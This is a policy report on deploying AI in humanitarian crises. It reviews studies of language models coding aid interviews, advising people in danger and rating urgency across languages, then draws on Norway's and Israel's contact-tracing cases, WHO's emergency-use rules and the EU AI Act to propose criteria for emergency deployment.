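Volunteers lacked two kinds of check on AI answers. Some answers need checking by an expert, who can do it remotely. For example, a doctor in Cairo can judge a drug dose over the phone. Other answers need checking by someone on the spot. A fundraiser in Khartoum said that a project's cost might change within a week as prices and the exchange rate moved. A health coordinator used AI to organise material but not to decide what a community needed, because "AI does not know the actual situation." Better models will probably reduce the need for remote experts, but they will do less to replace local people who know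 things nobody has written down, such as whether a well still works.

Whether an unchecked chatbot answer is useful depends on what the person would do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 families have a medical question. A doctor would advise 95 of them correctly and a chatbot 80, while 50 would guess correctly by themselves. Relying on the chatbot would then lead to 15 more wrong decisions where families can reach a doctor, but 30 fewer where they can't.

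The chatbot's advantage over guessing is smaller if a confident wrong answer does more damage than a wrong guess. Clear but wrong instructions could send a family across a front line when it might otherwise have stayed where it was. The chatbot gives 20 wrong answers where guessing gives 50, so it remains the better choice only if each of its errors does less than 2.5 times (50 ÷ 20) as much harm as a wrong guess.

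Nobody in the shelter knows these numbers. Someone would have to compare the chatbot's answers with a doctor's to learn that it is right 80 times in 100, and the fighting prevents that. If the girl recovers, she might have recovered anyway, and if she dies, people may not connect her death to the advice, so a community could use a tool for years without learning how often it is wrong.

People elsewhere can measure an AI system's error rate in advance, as the IRC did when its staff scored the answers of Signpost's assistant for six months. Such tests can show which kinds of question the system most often gets wrong, though a family cannot use them to check the answer it receives.

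### Sorting interviews by need

Aid agencies collect more interviews about people's needs than their staff can analyse. Analysts usually code the interviews by giving each one a label such as food, medical treatment or physical safety. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this.

The study used 150 synthetic interviews in which a camp resident describes unmet needs, often indirectly or in slang. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each interview from nine categories, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. In April 2026, 46 model configurations (20 models, many with several settings) coded every interview seven times with the same instructions, and each configuration's most frequent label for an interview counted as its answer.

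The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If a model and the human coders differ on 10 interviews in 100, and random labels would differ on 85, alpha is 1 − 10 ÷ 85 = 0.88. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached it. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, close to the 0.938 between the two human coders before the lead researcher stepped in.

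The average does not show which needs the models missed. Marston and colleagues examined the best version of each of 14 models, and 13 had particular trouble with physical safety. Six were weak at recognising discrimination, getting fewer than 80% of the 19 relevant interviews right. If a woman says that the clinic treated her neighbours but sent her home, and a model files this under medical treatment, the agency may send more medicine to a clinic that will turn her away again. People often only hint at violence or discrimination, because naming it to an interviewer can be dangerous. The models therefore did worst on some of the needs where mistakes do the most harm.

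These results probably overstate how well the models would do in practice. The interviews were in English, and the researchers generated them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Kobo, the organisation behind the study, has built AI coding into its data collection software and so has an interest in the outcome. The set-up was also better than most users would manage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.838 with extended reasoning but 0.651 without it, which is below the reliable range. A volunteer who pastes one interview into a free chatbot has no codebook and can't compare seven runs. However, newer models have come out since April and may do better.

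Marston and colleagues argue that the models should be compared with the programme officer who would otherwise code the interviews in a hurry and without training, and that the models may well do better. That is the right comparison for judging the models' benefit, but they did not test any such officers. Their finding on privacy is more practical, because an agency can run GPT-oss-120b, an openly available model that scored 0.876, on its own servers without sending interviews to an AI company, though it was one of the six models that were weak on discrimination.

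### Advice that people cannot follow

Sorting an interview is easier than advising the person who gave it. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) judged advice by whether the person could act on it. They wrote 400 messages asking for help, set in more than 80 regions and based on reports by the UN and human rights groups. Each message hints at an obstacle without stating it. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning, and the model has to infer that she lives in Afghanistan, which bars girls over 12 from school. People familiar with the regions checked 200 randomly chosen messages and recognised the situation in 94.5% of them.

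An AI judge scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. "Safety" below is the average of the scores for physical and social harm, and a higher score means safer advice.

| Model | Understood the situation | Person could follow the advice | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
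| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |

All 15 models scored higher on understanding a person's situation than on giving advice the person could follow, by 24% on average. Their advice tended to rely on the police being fair and people being able to speak freely. When a woman in the Middle East was being pressured to marry her rapist, models suggested calling the local police. Some advised a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

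Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, and for GPT-6.1 Sol the gap was only 5%. But the stronger models' advice was not much safer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored far above Kimi K2.6 on whether people could follow its advice, but about the same on safety. It also had the highest score for tone. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this combination of a caring tone and unsafe advice "paper empathy". It can mislead anyone who judges an answer by how it reads, and people without an expert often have no other way to judge.

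The safety scores may exaggerate the problem. The judge based them on the full hidden situation, but based the other scores on what it could infer from the message. A model could therefore lose safety points for a danger that the message barely hinted at. An experienced caseworker would also miss some of these dangers, though she would probably ask a question before giving advice. The test allowed only one message and was in English.

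*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising a problem and helping with it in conversations with people in mental distress. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply should contain. The median model of the 25 tested met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%, compared with 98.7% for replies written by clinicians. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step towards outside help 35.3% of the time.

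### The same emergency in thirty languages

People in crises often write in languages for which models have little training text. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) machine-translated 100 short English descriptions of disasters into 29 other languages and asked a model to rate the urgency of each.

One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area. The model rated it critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, the model often gave no usable rating. Eight native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi also rated the scenarios, and their ratings hardly depended on the language.

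The model was a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it officially supports only eight languages. The result is weak evidence of how a frontier system would rate the gas leak. It matters more for aid agencies that want a small model so they can work offline on a laptop or keep their data private. In exchange for privacy, they may get worse results in the languages of the people they serve. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the translations.

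On average, three of the four openly available models that Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested translated into English better than from English. For Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, the best scores out of 100 were 33 into English and 17 from English. The researchers treat scores below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss. An agency using such tools would understand people's messages better than people would understand its replies, and a mistranslated evacuation order is more dangerous than a mistranslated message to the agency.

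### Test scores and daily use

A model that scores well in tests may not do as well in daily use. Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks violence affecting aid work, worked with the company Dataminr to replace its software for finding relevant news articles. The new model was small and specialised, not a frontier system. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the old one after four months. Staff confirmed 3.6 times as many relevant articles as before, but checking took 3.2 times as much work, so most of the gain came from checking more articles and only a little from better selection.

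For articles on food security, the model's F1 score fell from 0.679 in testing to 0.014 in use. F1 combines how many of the relevant articles a model finds with how many of its finds are relevant, and its maximum is 1. Abilov and colleagues traced the drop to unclear guidance for the staff who labelled the articles. The model may have been much better than this score indicates, but nobody could tell because the labels used to check it were unreliable.

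### The case for adoption

The strongest reason to use AI despite these problems is that aid agencies have much less money. Annan writes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, that clinics are closing and that hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, if not millions, are expected by 2030. To reach as many people as before, agencies have to cut the cost of helping each person by a quarter.

The evidence for rising need is less clear. Annan puts the number of people in need at almost 260 million, while the International Rescue Committee's page about AI puts it at nearly 240 million. Annan also says a record of over 118 million people are displaced, but the International Rescue Committee itself reported in the summer that displacement had fallen for the first time in a decade, to nearly 118 million, largely because people had returned home, though their returns were fragile. The argument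 doesn't depend on rising need, since a 25% cut would be serious even if need were flat.

Signpost illustrates the shortage. It has reached 20 million people, but only about 591,000 of them, or 3%, through one-to-one guidance from a moderator. Not everyone who reads a page wants one-to-one guidance, but a tool that lets moderators answer faster could plausibly help many more of those who do. Having a person check every reply, as the IRC did, is the best solution so far to the verification problem, but this works only where a moderator is available.

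Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, accepts that AI can make aid more efficient but argues that no one can code it to make moral choices. Efficiency and moral choices are hard to separate. In Togo, a model that sorted phone subscribers by poverty made the aid programme more efficient but also determined which poor people got nothing.

Most of the IRC's other evidence concerns reach, cost or plans. One project is meant to combine AI with satellite images to find children missing from census records, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan says it could find 10–20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%, but the pilots in Somalia had not yet started. The IRC reports that teachers in early tests of the coaching chatbot aprendIA used it three or four times a week for 30 to 40 minutes, that 78% found it easy to use, and that users noticed more engaged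 pupils and a lighter workload.

The IRC can produce stronger evidence, as it did for a programme without AI. The International Rescue Committee (2026) reports a randomised trial of Learning through Play, a programme for refugee children in Ethiopia. Compared with the average education project in a crisis, the programme had four times the effect on social and emotional skills, twice the effect on numeracy and about the same effect on reading. It cost $40 per child.

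aprendIA costs $0.20 per child, 200 times less than that programme, so it would be equally good value with only a two-hundredth of the effect on each child. This is a serious argument for cheap tools. But a trial could hardly detect such a small effect, and the $0.20 probably leaves out teachers' time, which was between one and a half and almost three hours a week in the early tests. The IRC plans to research how aprendIA works in practice and will use the results to decide whether it merits a more rigorous study. The IRC expects the tool to reach 6.9 million children in Nigeria by 2028.

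## What an emergency does and does not permit

Emergency deployment means using a system in a crisis before it has passed the checks that normally apply. A crisis has several features, and each can justify relaxing some rules but not others, though people usually justify emergency deployment by citing only the emergency itself.

### Urgency, scale and broken institutions

A situation is urgent if harm will happen before the normal checks can finish. It has scale if more people need help than staff can reach in the usual way. Its institutions are broken if the bodies that would normally provide a service, approve a tool or hear a complaint cannot do so.

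| Feature | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | a shorter review now and the full one later | assuming that the tool works |
| Scale | a rougher method that reaches more people | skipping a test that takes the same time however many people the tool serves |
| Broken institutions | a substitute reviewer | no reviewer at all |

Suppose an aid agency receives 40,000 messages after an earthquake, and ten staff can each read 400 a day. Reading them all would take ten days, so scale is a good reason to let a model sort them. Urgency is a good reason to test the model for an afternoon instead of a month, using 300 messages that staff have already read. Neither scale nor urgency changes how many messages from trapped people the model overlooks. Scale makes the test more important, because the model will repeat any systematic mistake across all 40,000 messages.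 If the earthquake has shut down the national data protection office, the agency can ask another agency's ethics board to review the plan.

These features also end at different times. Many of Sudan's institutions still do not function, but an agency that has used a chatbot there for two years has had time to test it. In Congo, the Ebola epidemic was far larger in December 2026 than in May, but by autumn there had been enough time to complete a review that nobody could have finished in May.

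### The human rights test

Governments have claimed emergency powers for much longer than aid agencies have used software, so human rights law has the most developed rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets states limit some rights for reasons such as public health. It also lets them suspend some of their obligations when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. States regularly abused the power to suspend, and in 1984 a group of 31 independent experts drew up principles of interpretation in response, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights*. The result, the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), is guidance and not a treaty, and it addresses states, but an aid agency can borrow the test. In outline, a measure that restricts a right must meet five requirements:

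- **Legality:** a clear law, in force at the time, provides for the measure.
- **Necessity:** the measure meets a pressing need, and no less intrusive means would achieve the aim.
- **Proportionality:** the expected good outweighs the intrusion and the risk.
- **Time limit:** an emergency measure ends as soon as the emergency allows.
- **Review:** someone independent examines the measure promptly and at intervals, and people can challenge it.

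Lawyers divide these requirements up differently. *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020), guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), treats the search for the least intrusive option as part of proportionality. The state has to justify the measure, and its own opinion that the measure is needed is not enough.

Under the United Nations principles, neither economic difficulties alone nor the mere fear of a possible danger justifies suspending rights. By that standard, the 25% fall in aid that Annan describes is a good reason to look for cheaper tools, but it would not excuse a state from its human rights obligations. A state also may not suspend rights if the ordinary limits on rights for public health would be enough. Counting journeys during an epidemic would probably fall within those limits, so a ministry could justify it without emergency powers. No emergency permits medical or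 scientific experiments on people without their free consent.

### Norway: an app without a proven benefit

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched the contact-tracing app Smittestopp on 16 April 2020. The app used GPS to record each user's position and Bluetooth to record nearby phones, and sent both sets of data to a central store about once an hour. The institute wanted to warn people who had been near an infected person and to study how restrictions changed people's movements. Use was voluntary, but users could not consent to one purpose without the other.

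Datatilsynet's *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (12 June 2020), a letter from Norway's data protection authority, gave notice of a temporary ban on processing personal data through the country's Covid-19 app. A measure this intrusive would normally need an act of parliament, and the government had used a regulation instead. Datatilsynet accepted this because of the pandemic, but it did not accept the pandemic as an excuse for the lack of evidence that the app helped.

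On 3 June the app had 592,924 active users, just under 14% of people over 16, compared with the institute's target of 60%. Like TraceTogether, Smittestopp recorded a meeting only if both people used the app. If its users were a random 14% of the population, it would record about 2% of meetings, compared with 36% at the target. Warnings were available only in three test municipalities, where the institute had been able to compare the app with ordinary tracing for 28 people.

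Studying movement needs far fewer users than contact tracing. An expert group appointed by the health ministry thought that as little as 10% of the population could be enough. But the institute had not finished the software to anonymise and analyse the data, and the app had too few users for tracing. It nevertheless continued to collect the movements of more than half a million people.

The authority also found that the institute had not shown a need for GPS. At least 13 EU countries had developed apps that used only Bluetooth. The expert group said there had been few good alternatives to storing GPS and Bluetooth data centrally when the project began, but Google and Apple had since announced better Bluetooth tools. So a design that was defensible in March could fail the necessity test in June.

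The institute replied that it was too early to judge, because there were too few infections to tune the app and the risk would grow as the country reopened. Camilla Stoltenberg, its director-general, said in an NIPH announcement that stopping would mean "poorer preparedness" and lost time. The authority answered that the intrusion happens when the data are collected, whether or not anyone uses them. With an estimated 50 to 550 infected people in the country, users were giving up their privacy in June for a benefit that might come later. Bjørn Erik Thon, the authority's head, said that "the legality of Smittestopp hinges on its public benefit", according to *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (European Data Protection Board, 2020).

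The institute announced on 15 June that it would stop collecting data and delete what it had. The authority imposed the ban in July, and a replacement app came out on 21 December, according to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*. Norway had no app for six months. This probably did little harm, because an app that captured 2% of meetings would have prevented few infections unless many more people had used it. The ban explains only part of the gap, since the health ministry did not commission the replacement until October.

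### Israel: urgency loses weight with time

Israel assigned contact tracing to the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), which usually works on counter-terrorism. The agency used phone data to work out where an infected person had been in the 14 days before diagnosis and who had been close to them for more than 15 minutes. Unlike Norwegians, Israelis could not opt out of the tracking.

On 19 March 2020, when the programme was only days old, the Supreme Court ordered it to stop unless parliament set up committees to oversee it by 24 March. Parliament set them up on the day of the deadline. The main judgment, Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), followed on 26 April. The government had relied on a clause that let it give the agency extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests of the State". The judges held that this vague clause was sufficient for the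 government's decision of 31 March, because the virus was spreading too fast for parliament to pass a law. They added that urgency counts for less as time passes, so the government must justify each extension afresh. Once the decision expired at the end of April, the programme could continue only under a temporary act of parliament. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, thought it remarkable that the court was willing to stop, mid-emergency, a programme that the government presented as vital to public safety.

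The three judges disagreed about tracking journalists. The majority required an infected journalist's consent, to protect confidential sources. A journalist who refused would answer an investigator's questions and be asked to warn any sources personally. Justice Noam Sohlberg dissented, arguing that people the journalist had met would learn of the danger later and might infect their families in the meantime. He thought the right to life outweighed a remote risk to the sources of some 5,000 journalists. His argument from delay is more careful than most because he identified who would be worse off and why.

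Justice Hanan Melcer wrote that any future law should bar the use of the data in criminal investigations. Singapore had no such rule when it launched TraceTogether, and its police obtained the app's data for a murder case.

Parliament passed a temporary law. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva, explains that the government could call on the agency for at most 21 days at a time, after a team from several ministries had examined the need. On 1 March 2021 the court let the law stand by six votes to one but restricted its use. From 14 March the agency could track only infected people who did not cooperate with contact tracers, Ynetnews reported. The government also had to set clear criteria for using the technology, as Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) notes. The judges said that after such prolonged use the tracking was "no longer an unusual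 and short-term event, but a worrying practice".

There was some evidence that tracking helped. By December 2020, tracking alone had found 7% of the cases Israel detected, and investigators had found the rest by questioning people, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2021). This figure comes closer than most figures on phone data to measuring what tracking added, because it excludes the cases that investigators found. Some of the 7% would presumably have been detected anyway when the people fell ill, and the figure does not show how many healthy people the system sent into quarantine. Officials said that tracking had saved many lives, and the deputy health minister called the ruling a crime against Israelis' health.

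The restriction limited phone tracking to people who would not answer questions. But a cooperative patient cannot name a stranger who sat beside them on a bus, and tracking might have found that stranger. The court gave up some of the benefit to end a practice that had lasted, with breaks, for a year. That seems right for a method that spied on everyone, though a judge who gave more weight to the 7% could reasonably disagree.

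### Medicine: unproven treatments under observation

Medicine has detailed rules for using something before anyone knows whether it works. In 2014, when West Africa faced Ebola without a proven treatment, WHO developed a framework called monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI). Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*, set out WHO's current version. It has 12 criteria, which amount to roughly this:

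1. An authority has declared a public health emergency, and no proven treatment is satisfactory.
2. Researchers cannot start a trial immediately.
3. A scientific committee finds supporting evidence, at least from the laboratory or animals, and expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.
4. The regulator and an ethics committee approve the plan, which must reduce the risks and allocate scarce doses fairly.
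5. Each patient gives informed consent, and the community has a say.
6. Doctors record what happens and share the data.
7. The use lasts for a limited time, after which patients move to a trial or to ordinary care.

Emergency use also must not take staff or money from care that works, which was Erikson's objection to the pursuit of phone records in 2014. The emergency must not be a pretext for avoiding a feasible trial. Mastroleo and colleagues describe emergency use as a bridge to research, not a substitute for it. If everyone can get an unproven drug, few patients have a reason to join a trial, and doctors may never learn whether the drug works. Their examples from Covid-19 show that the criteria exclude a good deal. WHO considered plasma from recovered patients acceptable, preferably in trials. It did not recommend the BCG tuberculosis vaccine, because there was no evidence it protected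 against Covid-19 and diverting supplies could have left newborns without it. Drinking chlorine dioxide, an industrial bleach, was forbidden outright.

Ebola also shows why trials matter. In 2014, doctors gave some patients the antibody drug ZMapp based on laboratory and animal evidence. In a later trial in Congo, patients who received either of two newer antibody drugs were less likely to die than those who received ZMapp. Doctors would not have learned this by continuing to use ZMapp alone.

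The framework's definition of a treatment is useful for AI. Taking aspirin for a headache and taking it to prevent a heart attack are different interventions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Likewise, translating a leaflet and suggesting a drug dose are different interventions even if the same model does both. A caseworker who asks a translation chatbot which refugees are lying is using a proven product in an unproven way, which doctors call off-label use.

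The comparison has limits. WHO wrote the MEURI framework for drugs and biological products, and says that even diagnostic tests may need different rules. A drug's composition stays the same, but a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. Patients can consent to a drug, but when a volunteer pastes a list of families into a chatbot, the families are not there to be asked. Schaefer (2024), who criticises MEURI, describes its design as something of a middle ground between the ethics of treating patients and the ethics of research. Aid agencies that use AI are often in that middle ground without any framework.

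### The emergency clause in the EU's AI law

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements, before they enter service. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority authorise a system for a limited period while the assessment continues, for reasons such as protecting life and health. If there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs, though this does not reverse actions already taken, such as an evacuation based on a flood forecast.

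The authority may grant the exception only if it concludes that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The emergency therefore postpones the formal proof of compliance but does not change the standard. It is less clear how an authority could reach a sound conclusion in two days about a system whose full assessment takes months.

| | WHO's monitored emergency use | Article 46 |
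|---|---|---|
| What the emergency excuses | the lack of sufficient evidence from trials | the unfinished conformity assessment |
| What someone must still show | early evidence, and benefits likely to outweigh risks | compliance with the act's requirements |
| Consent of the people affected | yes, individually | not a condition |
| Duty to find out whether people are better off | yes | no |
| End | a limited time, then a trial or ordinary care | a limited period, while the assessment continues |

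In medicine, doctors may start with more uncertainty but must then reduce it. Under Article 46, a system could be used in an emergency, meet every requirement and complete its assessment without anyone learning whether it had helped.

The clause, Article 46 of the act, has little practical effect yet because it applies before the rules to which it is an exception. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, left that date unchanged for Article 46 but postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what they must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An authorisation also covers only the territory of the country that grants it, so it would be of no use to an agency working in Sudan.

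### Experiments on people in crisis

Nothing like WHO's criteria binds aid agencies that try out new software. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald argued in 2017 that aid agencies were in effect experimenting on people in crises, with technologies such as biometrics, data modelling and cargo drones. They distinguished between managing an existing risk and introducing a new one. An agency that delivers food in a war is managing an existing risk, but if it also collects fingerprints from the people in the food queue, it introduces a new one, because someone may seize the database. Other fields control such new risks with rules for experiments, while aid agencies tend to call the same activity innovation.

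If they are right, the ban on scientific experimentation without free consent, which holds even in an emergency, becomes relevant. Whether the use of an AI system counts as an experiment depends largely on its main aim. Under WHO's framework, emergency use is not research if its main aim is to help the people who receive it. Offering a chatbot to help displaced people find insulin would meet that condition, but a company offering a free chatbot in a camp mainly to see how its model handles a dialect would not. Providers may say they are helping in either case, so it matters that a written plan states the aim before the results are in.

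An agency that carefully records outcomes looks more like an experimenter than one that records nothing. But an agency that keeps no records exposes people to the same risk and learns nothing from it. Keeping records is the better practice, provided that the agency tells people and lets them refuse.

McDonald has also argued that digital tools can give their users a kind of emergency power. A government that declares an emergency has to announce it, give reasons and eventually end it. A phone company that releases records in a disaster, or an agency that switches on a new system, can set aside the usual protections without declaring an emergency that must later end. The idea fits Canada's mobility programme, which would have continued long after the first emergency if nobody had noticed the tender. It fits the Sudanese volunteers less well, because a volunteer who asks a chatbot how to treat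 a seizure has no power over anyone, although one who uploads a list of neighbours makes a decision on their behalf.

### Delay is also a choice

The usual reply to calls for a review is that waiting harms people too, and that those who make such calls rarely have to answer for the deaths that occur in the meantime. This is often true. Sohlberg made this argument about the contacts of infected journalists, and Stoltenberg made it about an app that Norway might need in the autumn.

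Delaying a tool deprives people of any benefit it would have brought in the meantime, so the loss can't be known until someone knows whether the tool works. That loss was probably close to nothing in Norway and larger in Israel, where tracking found cases that investigators had missed. Melcer invoked the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible catastrophe before the evidence is complete. Critics of new technology usually invoke the same principle to stop it. The principle cannot settle the dispute, because both acting and waiting may do harm that nobody can yet measure.

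The argument from delay is right when people face serious harm soon, nothing better is available, there is some evidence that the tool works, and a mistake would do less damage than going without the tool. An Ebola patient offered ZMapp in 2014 was in that position, and the family sheltering with a girl who is having a seizure may be too. The critics are right when an adequate alternative exists, when the risk falls on people who gain nothing and cannot refuse, or when the crisis has lasted long enough for a proper review. Using an AI agent to suspend ration cards in the third year of a war meets all three of these conditions if staff could check the cards themselves. Many cases fall in between, and in those the agency has to work out whether a short pilot is worth the wait.

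Much of the delay is avoidable. The United Nations principles require states to set the procedure for declaring an emergency in advance, and WHO wants countries to build up their scientific reviewers in advance too. In 2014, West African regulators and operators had to negotiate over phone records from scratch while the epidemic grew. An agency that could have tested its system before the emergency but didn't is to blame for the delay, but the person who needs help now is not. The Israeli court's first ruling offers a reasonable approach in such a case, which is to allow the use for a few weeks and require a new decision, on better grounds, before extending it.

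## Criteria for emergency deployment by aid agencies

An aid agency that wants to use a system before it has passed the usual checks needs a way to decide whether to go ahead, preferably one that a few people can work through in an afternoon. Human rights law, WHO's rules for unproven treatments and the EU's AI Act each supply part of the answer, but none was written with an aid agency's new software in mind. The eight conditions below are this report's inferences from the cases described so far, not an official standard. Someone who weighs those cases differently could reasonably reach a different list.

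1. **Named decision.** The agency can say which decision the system will improve, who takes it and by when.
2. **Evidence.** The system has worked in comparable conditions, or the agency tests it in stages before relying on it.
3. **Least intrusive means.** No available method that asks less of people would work about as well.
4. **Lawful basis, notice and refusal.** The use is lawful, people can find out about it, and anyone who refuses still gets aid.
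5. **Timely checking.** Someone competent can check each output before it takes effect. Otherwise the agency uses the system only where mistakes are minor and reversible.
6. **Group harm.** The agency has assessed what the system could do to communities as well as to individuals.
7. **Scope and end date.** A document states the permitted uses, the day the permission lapses and how the agency will manage without the system.
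8. **Independent stop.** A body outside the project can halt it.

Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, also argue that before an agency deploys a system, it should settle who controls the data, who can contest an output and who gets a remedy. They think an agency that can't provide effective safeguards should usually not use the system.

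### Where the conditions come from

Comparing Congo with Norway shows most clearly why an agency needs to name the decision a system will inform. Flowminder wrote in its May report that the analysis should help officials decide where to concentrate surveillance outside the three worst-hit zones, and WHO says that such estimates led it to strengthen its operations in Kisangani early. The Norwegian institute behind Smittestopp collected the movements of half a million people before it had finished the software to analyse them. The decision should be as specific as where to send two spare teams on Monday. "Better situational awareness" would not count, because nobody could tell whether the system had improved it.

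The condition on evidence comes from the 2014 Ebola proposals, which relied heavily on a study of malaria, and from the International Rescue Committee's Signpost assistant. The committee had measured that the assistant still failed nearly one time in four, so it knew not to let the assistant answer people unsupervised. For a frontier AI system, comparable conditions include the same task, language and model version.

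The condition on less intrusive means also comes from Norway, whose app used GPS when at least 13 EU countries had managed with Bluetooth. The condition applies only when the less intrusive tool works about as well, because a far better tool can justify a somewhat greater intrusion. In Haiti, the better gravity model performed close enough to the phone model to make a ministry hesitate.

The Rohingya registration shows that a right to refuse does little to protect people who do not know about it. UNHCR says that it offered families that right, but nearly all the refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had not mentioned the transfer of their data. Vinck and Pham add that people cannot choose meaningfully when they cannot foresee later uses, commercial processing or links with other datasets. An agency therefore has to limit those later uses itself, even when people have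 signed a consent form.

The condition on checking comes from Sudan, where volunteers found AI most useful when they could least verify it, and from Signpost, where a person read every reply. For review to be a real safeguard, according to Vinck and Pham, the reviewer needs the authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits and the local context, and access to the inputs and outputs. The people affected also need a way to appeal. One Sudanese volunteer warned Ali and colleagues that people should be able to do a task themselves before they hand it to AI, because otherwise "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant". Reviewers also need enough time. A nurse who approves 600 chatbot answers in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If she needs three minutes, she can check only 160, and the agency would have to send out only those 160 a day or limit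 unchecked answers to matters where an error does little damage.

Agencies need to assess harm to groups because tables of people's movements after the battle for Kunduz could have shown the Taliban where people had fled, even though the tables protected individuals.

Canada's mobility programme, which was justified by an emergency in 2020 but could have run until 2026, shows why emergency deployments need an end date. They also need an exit plan, which is probably the requirement agencies are most likely to forget. When Marston and colleagues tested AI models for sorting aid interviews, six of the seven that met both of the study's standards ran on the commercial services of three Western companies. An agency that dismisses its translators and relies on one of these companies can't easily leave if the price rises or the model changes.

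The last condition is based on two cases in which outside oversight worked. Norway's data protection authority stopped Smittestopp while the institute running it still thought it was too early to judge, and Israel's Supreme Court repeatedly made the government justify phone tracking. Outside oversight matters because people who build a tool in a crisis are usually the last to conclude that it isn't needed.

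### Which conditions bend under urgency

Five of the conditions can take a quicker form when people will come to harm before the full version is complete.

| Condition | In normal times | When time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | published results from a similar setting | an afternoon's test on old cases, then a pilot |
| Least intrusive means | a search that includes tools the agency could build | a comparison with what is available this week |
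| Lawful basis, notice and refusal | individual notice, and consent where people are free to give it | notice by radio or text message, and a public interest basis |
| Group harm | a full assessment with the communities concerned | a conversation with a few trusted people from each group at risk |
| Independent stop | approval before the start | approval within two weeks of the start, from a substitute body if necessary |

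The other criteria apply in full even in an emergency. Naming the decision that the system will inform takes a minute, and an agency that can't do so during an emergency has no emergency use for the system. Writing down the permitted uses and an end date takes perhaps an hour. The requirement that people can refuse without losing aid also applies throughout, because a hungry person is least able to refuse when the crisis is at its worst.

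Checking the system's answers is the requirement most tempting to relax, since reviewers are scarcest when the need is greatest. A wrong drug dose is just as harmful in an emergency, so if nobody can check the answers, the agency should narrow what the system does. Ali and colleagues similarly accept that an unverified answer can serve as provisional information when someone must act at once, but not as the sole basis for a decision with serious consequences.

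Agencies can keep using a useful system past its end date if officials renew the permission. Euronews' *Ebola cases in Congo surpass 12,000 in fastest-growing outbreak* (2026) appeared in late November, so a three-month permission granted in May would have expired while the epidemic was still growing. Officials would have had to decide in August whether to renew it, with far better evidence than they had in May.

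### Is a pilot worth the wait?

A pilot delays help for most people, which is hard to defend if the tool works. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the tool is to work and on what would happen if it failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis will last 26 weeks and an agency has a new chatbot that tells people where to get treatment. With probability p, the chatbot works and helps 100 people a week. Otherwise it harms 60 people a week, for instance by sending them to closed clinics. The agency can launch it for everyone now, or first test it on 10% of the people for three weeks to learn whether it works, and then launch it for everyone or drop it.

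| | If the tool works | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 26 × 100 = 2,600 helped | 26 × 60 = 1,560 harmed |
| Pilot first | (3 × 10) + (23 × 100) = 2,330 helped | 3 × 6 = 18 harmed |

If one person harmed cancels out one person helped, the expected results are:

launch now = 2,600p − 1,560(1 − p) = 4,160p − 1,560

pilot first = 2,330p − 18(1 − p) = 2,348p − 18

The pilot deprives 270 people of help if the tool works and spares 1,542 people harm if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the tool works, the expected loss and benefit are equal when 270p = 1,542(1 − p), which gives p = 0.85. The agency should therefore run the pilot unless it is more than about 85% sure that the tool works.

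An agency that is 60% confident can expect to help a net 936 people if it launches now and 1,391 if it pilots first. At 90% confidence, launching now is better, but only slightly, with 2,184 people helped compared with 2,095. Wrongly skipping the pilot therefore reduces the expected number of people helped by much more than wrongly running one.

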